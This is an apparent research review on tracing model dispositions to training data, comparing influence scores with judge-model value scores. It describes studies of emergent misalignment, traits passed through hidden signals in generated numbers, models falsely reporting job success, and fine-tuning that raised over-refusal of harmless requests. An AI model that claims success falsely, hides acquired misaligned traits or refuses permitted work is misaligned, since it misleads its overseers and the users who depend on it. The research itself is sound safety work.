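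Both tests measured how well the model predicts text. The example queries are questions and search phrases without answers, so a section could score highly by making the words "animal welfare" more predictable, whether or not it made the model more sympathetic to animals. An article attacking cage-free eggs might have scored just as well. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure what a chatbot tells users.

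They also fine-tuned one model on the edits alone and another on the random passages alone. The first had a perplexity of 8.4 on the animal-welfare text and the second 12.4. The abstract describes this text as held out, but according to the methods section, the researchers tested each model on the same two sets of passages they had used for training. A model predicts a passage better after training on it, so this comparison adds little evidence.

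Brazilek and colleagues also argue that the edits have already shaped the largest commercial models, because Wikipedia gets extra weight in training and other websites repeat the same facts. They estimate that the effect in such models is only two to five times weaker than in their experiments. This seems far too optimistic, because edits made up half of the documents in their fine-tuning runs but are a minute fraction of a corpus of trillions of tokens. They disclose that they are affiliated with animal-welfare research organizations, and that one of them belongs to the group that made the edits. An independent replication, with queries that measure the model's attitude, would be especially valuable here.

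### Telling kinds of text apart and ranking within a kind

The studies suggest that content scores distinguish one kind of text from another well but are much weaker at ranking texts of the same kind by their effect. WildGuard separated bad advice from good almost perfectly but poorly predicted which bad advice did the most damage. The Wikipedia label identified the text that mattered for animal-welfare queries, but not which of the edits mattered most.

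A good classifier can be better than attribution at describing text. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples in a fine-tuning set of 10,000 ordinary conversations and measured how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first, using a score that is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.01 for a random one. In a harder version, the ordinary data included safe answers to toxic requests, such as refusals.

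| Method | Ordinary conversations | With safe answers to toxic requests |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Similar activations, 8-billion-parameter Llama | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Gradient similarity, 8-billion-parameter Llama | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| EK-FAC, 1-billion-parameter Pythia | 0.57 | 0.31 |

The attribution methods wrongly flagged many of the refusals as unsafe examples. The queries were unsafe exchanges, and the refusals contain the same toxic requests. A contrast query, which subtracts a safe version of the exchange, might have helped. Even so, a high influence rank does not show that a value score has mislabelled a document.

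Whether a score also predicts influence will depend on the mix of documents. Most pages in a web corpus have nothing to do with deception or cruelty, so a value score could show high enrichment by finding the few that do, yet be nearly useless for ranking the pages it flags. A filter with a single cut-off relies mainly on the difference between kinds of text, where the evidence for content scores is strongest. Giving a page that scores 5 less weight than one that scores 4 relies on the order within a kind, where two of the three studies suggest that the scores are weak.

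Of the three studies, only the toxicity study trained models from scratch, and influence had a smaller advantage there than in the fine-tuning studies. Ranking whole documents by influence did worse than the classifier. Influence did better only after the researchers switched to scoring tokens and using a contrast query, and most of the final improvement came from the penalty. It therefore remains unproven that influence identifies the pretraining documents behind a disposition better than a good content score does.

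## When value scores and influence disagree

Suppose an attribution run for false claims of success ranks job logs near the top. Each log reports an error and then ends with "completed successfully", but a judge scored all of them as neutral on an honesty rubric. There are several possible reasons for the disagreement. The judge may have missed the errors. The attribution method may return logs for every query. The query may have captured the format of status reports more than lying. The logs may have a noticeable effect only when there are thousands of them. Or they may affect the model through something an honesty rubric doesn't cover, such as a habit of ending on good news.

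| Cause | Sign | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric misread the text | The mismatched documents share a surface feature, and people grade them differently from the judge | Change only that feature and score the text again |
| The attribution is wrong | The ranking changes with the seed, or the method missed the planted documents | Train with and without the mismatched documents |
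| The query captured topic or format | A control query without the behavior gives a similar ranking | Rebuild the query in another format or on another topic |
| The effect belongs to a group | Removing the top documents does no more than removing random ones | Add the whole group to training data that lacks it |
| The document acts through something the rubric does not read | Retraining confirms the effect, and people agree that the text looks harmless | Keep the subject and change the form, or the model that wrote the text |

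### Choosing which documents to examine

A reasonable sample might contain 200 documents with high influence and a harmless value score, 200 with little influence and a bad value score, and 200 on which the two measures agree. Without the third group, researchers can't tell whether an error rate of 20% in the first two is unusual. The third group should match the others in topic and length, and graders shouldn't know which group a document came from.

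Choosing documents because their scores disagree also selects for errors in both scores. If influence scores have a reliability of 0.3, a document four standard deviations above average in one training run will, on average, be only 1.2 standard deviations above in the next. Researchers should therefore recompute influence with a second training seed before they try to explain a disagreement, because many of the largest disagreements will probably disappear.

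After that, it makes sense to run the tests in order, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. Regrading 600 documents takes a few days of reading. A new query takes a few GPU-hours if the document gradients are already stored. Retraining comes last because it needs the most resources.

### The rubric misread the text

A language-model judge can make the same mistake on thousands of documents. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language-model judges with crowd ratings on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups.

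To show that the pronoun caused the errors, the researchers changed only "you" to the third person. Haiku labeled a comment toxic when it recommended that "you" read an awesome article, but non-toxic when "you" was changed to "they". Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so toxicity appeared to rise by 0.93 percentage points per level in Haiku's labels, while it fell by 0.12 points in the crowd's labels. The pronoun edits removed about two thirds of the false rise.

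The usual check, overall agreement with human labels, can miss this kind of error. When Haiku and Gemma, an open Google model, each flagged as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku's numerical ratings agreed with the crowd better than Gemma's labels did. Yet toxicity rose with depth in Haiku's ratings, while it fell in Gemma's labels and the crowd's. The judge's errors matter if they vary with the quantity under study, which for value scores is influence. For example, if the query consists of an assistant's answers, which often address the user as "you", conversational web pages could rank highly for influence and also receive bad scores, and the two rankings would agree for no good reason.

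A placebo check can detect this. Researchers take only the documents that people consider harmless and compute the enrichment of the judge's flags among the most influential ones, which should be about 1. If it is 3, the judge's false alarms are concentrated among the influential documents.

Yue and Vance also describe a correction that needs few human labels. They sample comments for human rating with known probabilities, use the judge's scores to predict the remaining labels, and adjust the predictions by the errors found in the sample. This gives an unbiased estimate of any weighted sum of human labels, however bad the judge is. A thousand labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising pattern. The covariance between a harm label and influence is also a weighted sum of labels, with weights that depend only on the influence scores, so the method should work there too.

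### The attribution is wrong

When a judge and an attribution method disagree, the judge may be right. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a model on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of general questions. They then used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained.

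| How they chose the examples | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Similar change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a classifier trained on activations) | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC left 1,751 risky examples in the data, and removing the examples it selected helped little more than removing random ones. Anyone who trusted the EK-FAC ranking would have concluded that the judge was flagging the wrong examples. In the bad-advice study, EK-FAC slightly outperformed a content classifier on a similar mixture, so the failure here probably came from the particular query, data or settings.

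In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues recommend ruling out errors in the estimate before giving up on an explanation. They suggest comparing scores that follow the training run with the results of retraining a small model. For the job logs, researchers could train a small model with and without them, using several seeds. If the logs have no effect on a model that does respond to the planted conversations about hidden failures, the influence scores were probably wrong about the logs.

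### The query captured something else

Control queries can catch a shared format, but a query can also capture a behavior other than the one it is meant to test. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) ranks the values that models express when a question involves an implicit choice between two values. For some of these values, such as respect for intellectual property, the example answers that showed the value most strongly were mostly refusals, so a model that simply refuses more would score higher on them. A query built from those answers would partly trace refusal, and documents that teach refusal would rank highly whatever their value scores. To address this, the study uses new questions and example answers that avoid refusals. For the job logs, the equivalent would be to ask about the failed task in a casual chat instead of a status report.

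A high influence score for a document that resembles the query in format isn't always an error, though, because a document that shares the query's task can have a real effect even if it covers another subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one cell of a grid with three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misalignment spread most strongly to prompts with the same task, and the subject made less difference. Harmful medical tutoring affected financial tutoring more than it affected medical critiques.

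If the query changes, the evaluation must therefore change to match. If removing the job logs reduces false claims of success in status reports but not in casual chats, the model learned from the logs a habit specific to status reports. The influence scores would correctly reflect that habit, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a general disposition.

### The effect belongs to a group

An influence ranking always has a top document, even when no document had much influence. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes a model that learned to validate a user's psychotic beliefs. The most influential training example favored compliance and the least influential one favored refusal, but this doesn't explain why the examples that favored compliance outweighed those that favored refusal.

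Rosser and Lee's main experiment shows that the top-ranked examples can account for little of a model's behavior. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviors that appeared, including bold text, politically liberal answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with the same kinds of method as in the control, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most behaviors, this did no better than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling", yet removing the top 10% had no effect on how often the model validated feelings. The exception was refusal, which filtering reduced.

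Two other findings make it less likely that this result means the attribution failed. First, the judge and the probe had passed the control with risky financial advice, though EK-FAC had barely passed. Second, removing related examples won't stop a behavior that unrelated ones can also produce, and most of the behaviors still appeared when Rosser and Lee trained the model on coding problems alone. Some were weaker, and refusal did not increase at all.

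There are at least three ways for this to happen:

- Every example contributes a little. Removing any 10% then takes away about a tenth of the effect.
- The examples are redundant, and any small part of them is enough. Removing 10% then changes nothing.
- The model already had the behavior, and fine-tuning only brought it out. The documents responsible are then in an earlier stage of training.

Adding a group of documents to data that lacks them can help distinguish these explanations. Rosser and Lee tested refusal this way. They added the top-ranked 25% of examples to the coding problems, and refusal came back. To check whether the untuned model already had the behaviors, they started its reasoning with the word "Okay". For some behaviors, this closed the gap with the fine-tuned model, so they favor the third explanation. But filtering worked only somewhat better when they started from an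 earlier checkpoint that had much less assistant-like training. Their runs used small add-on weights and 1% of the original fine-tuning data, and they call their explanation a hypothesis.

Some evidence also suggests that values can be spread thinly through a dataset. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* predicts how fine-tuning will change a model's values by comparing the average representation of the training examples with a representation of each value. A random 1% of the examples gave similar predictions to the full set. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reports a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes for one set of paired preferred and rejected answers. A value score averaged over a dataset could likewise predict changes in a model's values even if the scores of single documents did not.

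### The document acts through something the rubric does not read

Two texts on the same subject can have different training effects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for web pages behind emergent misalignment. They worked with four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters in five steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on subtly harmful advice and another on good advice from the same field.
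2. Use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, to find features that were more active in the harmful copy.
3. Add each feature's direction to the activations of an aligned model and see whether it misbehaves. One feature produced 62% misaligned answers.
4. Rank one million web documents by how strongly they activate each of the 23 features they chose to trace from those that caused misbehavior.
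5. Fine-tune models on top-ranked documents.

The ranking surfaced pages about fictional villains, stories of domination and control, first-person accounts of abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. A rubric for harmful content might flag some of these, but it is unlikely to flag sarcasm or a survivor's account.

Training on this text did not reliably cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues cleaned up the documents, had a model write a user prompt for each one, and fine-tuned on up to 1,000 of them. The highest rate of misaligned answers in any run was 4.58%, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent. They then had a model write a new question and answer based on each document. After fine-tuning on 1,000 of these synthetic pairs, the largest model gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time and incoherent answers less than 10% of the time. With synthetic pairs made from random documents,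 3.96% of answers were misaligned.

Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned in this evaluation, which exaggerates the difference between human-written and synthetic text. Among coherent answers only, the misalignment rates are about 6.7% and 11.5%. Each rate comes from just 240 answers to eight questions. Before training, Vetter and colleagues had a judge model score the top-ranked documents and pairs for misalignment and kept the highest-scoring ones, so some of the advantage over random documents may come from the judge rather than the features.

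The study ranks documents by activation, not by how much training on them changed the model. The documents came from OLMo 3's public web data, which stood in for the four models' undisclosed corpora. So the ranking doesn't identify the pages that gave these models their villain features, and the failed fine-tuning doesn't rule out that such pages played a role in pretraining. The study does show that a score for subject matter can miss a large difference in effect. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether that difference comes from the question-and-answer format or from the wording of model-written text. Testing human-written questions and answers on the same subjects could settle this.

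*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found a similar gap with buggy code. Fine-tuning on it lowered some safety-related values. Predictions from text embeddings, which represent what a text is about, missed the change, while predictions from the model's own activations correlated moderately with it. However, a text embedding captures much less than a good judge would notice, and a judge that checked the code might have found the bugs. The paper describes its prediction results overall as somewhat inconclusive.

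In subliminal learning, training data passes on a trait that even a perfect reader could not find in it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A model fine-tuned on numbers from a misaligned model gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time. When the researchers put the owl numbers in the prompt instead of training on them, the preference didn't appear. The effect required both models to start from the same base model, or from closely matched ones.

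Subliminal learning is fragile in open models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to each weight matrix and leaves the original weights unchanged. One model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a medium-sized add-on, but only to 10.3% with a very large one. With the medium-sized add-on, the preference was only 12.9% when the model ran without the system prompt used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

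Subliminal learning is an unlikely reason for a mismatch on ordinary web text, because pretraining updates all the weights and most web pages don't come from a copy of the model in training. It is more plausible for synthetic documents written by an earlier version of the same model. Researchers can test for it by having an unrelated model write the same kind of document. If the effect disappears, it probably came from the model that wrote the original documents.

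### Confirming a cause by changing the data

Most of these tests end by changing the training data. Removing a document measures what it contributed given everything else in the corpus, so redundant documents can all appear useless. An influence score describes the effect of upweighting a document, but it assumes that the change in weight is tiny. Rewriting a document replaces what the model learns from it. A late-training trial trains copies of a checkpoint from near the end of pretraining, with and without the documents.

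Removing training examples can reduce a behavior when it has a narrow source. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a model learned during preference training to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Filtering out the examples that a probe flagged and then retraining significantly reduced this compliance.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model admits that a question has no answer. They took the 2.5% predicted to encourage this most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most, and retrained four models with those examples deleted, counted twice, or given rewritten responses. Deleting the examples or counting them twice had weak, inconsistent effects and did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the responses changed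 the behavior in the intended direction, by much more than rewriting random examples did.

They repeated the experiment with one 7-billion-parameter model, this time for refusing harmful requests. The table gives the model's scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where higher is safer. The model scored 0.841 without any change to the data.

| Change | Examples predicted to encourage refusal | Examples predicted to discourage refusal | Random examples |
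|---|---|---|---|
| Counted twice | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Counting examples twice moved the score opposite to the predicted direction, but the changes were small enough to be noise. Rewriting examples to comply had by far the largest effect, especially for the top-ranked examples.

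It is tempting to conclude that rewriting vindicates the influence scores, but it tests something else. A document's score is qᵀH⁻¹d, where d is the gradient of the original text. Rewriting replaces d with a new gradient d′, so the expected change in the query loss is

(qᵀH⁻¹d − qᵀH⁻¹d′) / N

In the two-parameter example, document A scores 0.2 and document B scores 1. Deleting B raises the query loss by 1/N. If a rewritten version of A had the gradient (0, −3), its score would be −3, and replacing A with it would raise the query loss by 3.2/N. A would then be the better document to rewrite, even though it had less influence.

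Luo and colleagues make the same distinction. Their result suggests that influence scores can find examples relevant to a behavior, but the scores were poor at predicting what would happen if those examples were given more or less weight. That prediction matters more for value scores, because filtering removes documents rather than rewriting them.

Rewriting is also harder with web pages, which have no separate response to replace. Rewriting could still test a specific explanation. For example, if a story in which an AI gets away with lying seems to encourage deception, researchers can write a version in which the lie fails, keep everything else the same, and train a model on each version.

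Late-training trials are often the most practical option for pretraining data. At the rate of Tice and colleagues' runs, training a 7-billion-parameter model on five billion tokens takes about 180 GPU-hours, so a team could run several seeds. But the result applies only to documents seen late in training. Those documents had a much larger effect in Tice and colleagues' runs, so a trial can overstate the effect of the same documents seen earlier. A trial can also understate the effect if the model has already learned what the documents teach. Matlin and colleagues suggest branching from several checkpoints to see how the effect changes.

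Unlearning is a weaker check because a suppressed behavior can return when the model trains on unrelated facts. Matlin and colleagues would use unlearning only to screen candidates.

Every trial should also measure side effects against limits set in advance. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the top examples as refusals, the model became safer on most tests of harmful requests. But its score on XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

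### Five questions that need different evidence

Matlin and colleagues separate five questions about training data and describe what an answer to each leaves open.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Influence scores for a stated behavior and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data would be useful in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Reading the documents and comparing rival explanations | Whether the model depends on the pattern that readers see |
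| Does the relationship predict new cases? | Predictions checked on data that played no part in forming them | Whether changing the training data would have the predicted effect |
| Does the change to the data help? | Training with and without the change, and measuring side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account that links the data, the model's representations and its behavior | Which data to choose next |

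Researchers don't have to answer the questions in order. They can find a filter that works before they know why it works, or a correct explanation that may not lead to a useful filter. In the persona-feature study, the pages about villains suggest an answer to the second question, and the fine-tuning runs address the fourth question for one kind of training. The study can't answer the first question, because activation doesn't measure contribution and the documents may not have been in the models' training data.

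The third question is easy to mistake for the fourth. Even if a revised honesty rubric predicts the influence scores of new job logs very well, it could be predicting the attribution method's errors along with real effects, and only a training run can separate the two.

### Deciding what to change

The rubric needs fixing when blind graders agree with each other but not with the judge, and this happens more often on the mismatched documents than on the others. Researchers should then correct the specific mistake, rescore the corpus, and repeat the comparison on documents they haven't yet examined. They shouldn't adjust the rubric to match the influence ranking, because that would turn a score for honesty into a predictor of one model's response to one query, and influence rankings can differ a lot between models.

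If people confirm the value scores and the mismatched documents have no effect in retraining, the attribution is more likely to be wrong, provided that the same retraining can detect the planted documents. The mismatch is then not evidence against the value scores. The same applies when the ranking changes with the seed or the control fails. If the ranking depends on the query's format, researchers should write a new query and keep the old one in the published results so that readers can see how much the choice mattered.

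Documents that look harmless but have a confirmed effect need a second label. Developers can record each document's format, whether a model wrote it and, if so, which one. Changing the honesty rubric to flag cheerful job logs would make it worse at measuring honesty.

Researchers should drop claims about single documents when removing the top-ranked ones has no more effect than removing random ones, several methods that passed the control agree on this, and adding the whole group still changes the behavior. They can then report the group's effect, measured by training with and without it, and use value scores to define which documents belong to the group. For example, they might find that job logs as a whole make false claims of success more common, but have no evidence about which logs matter most. A developer could then give all job logs less weight, after testing the reduced weight as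 well as full removal.
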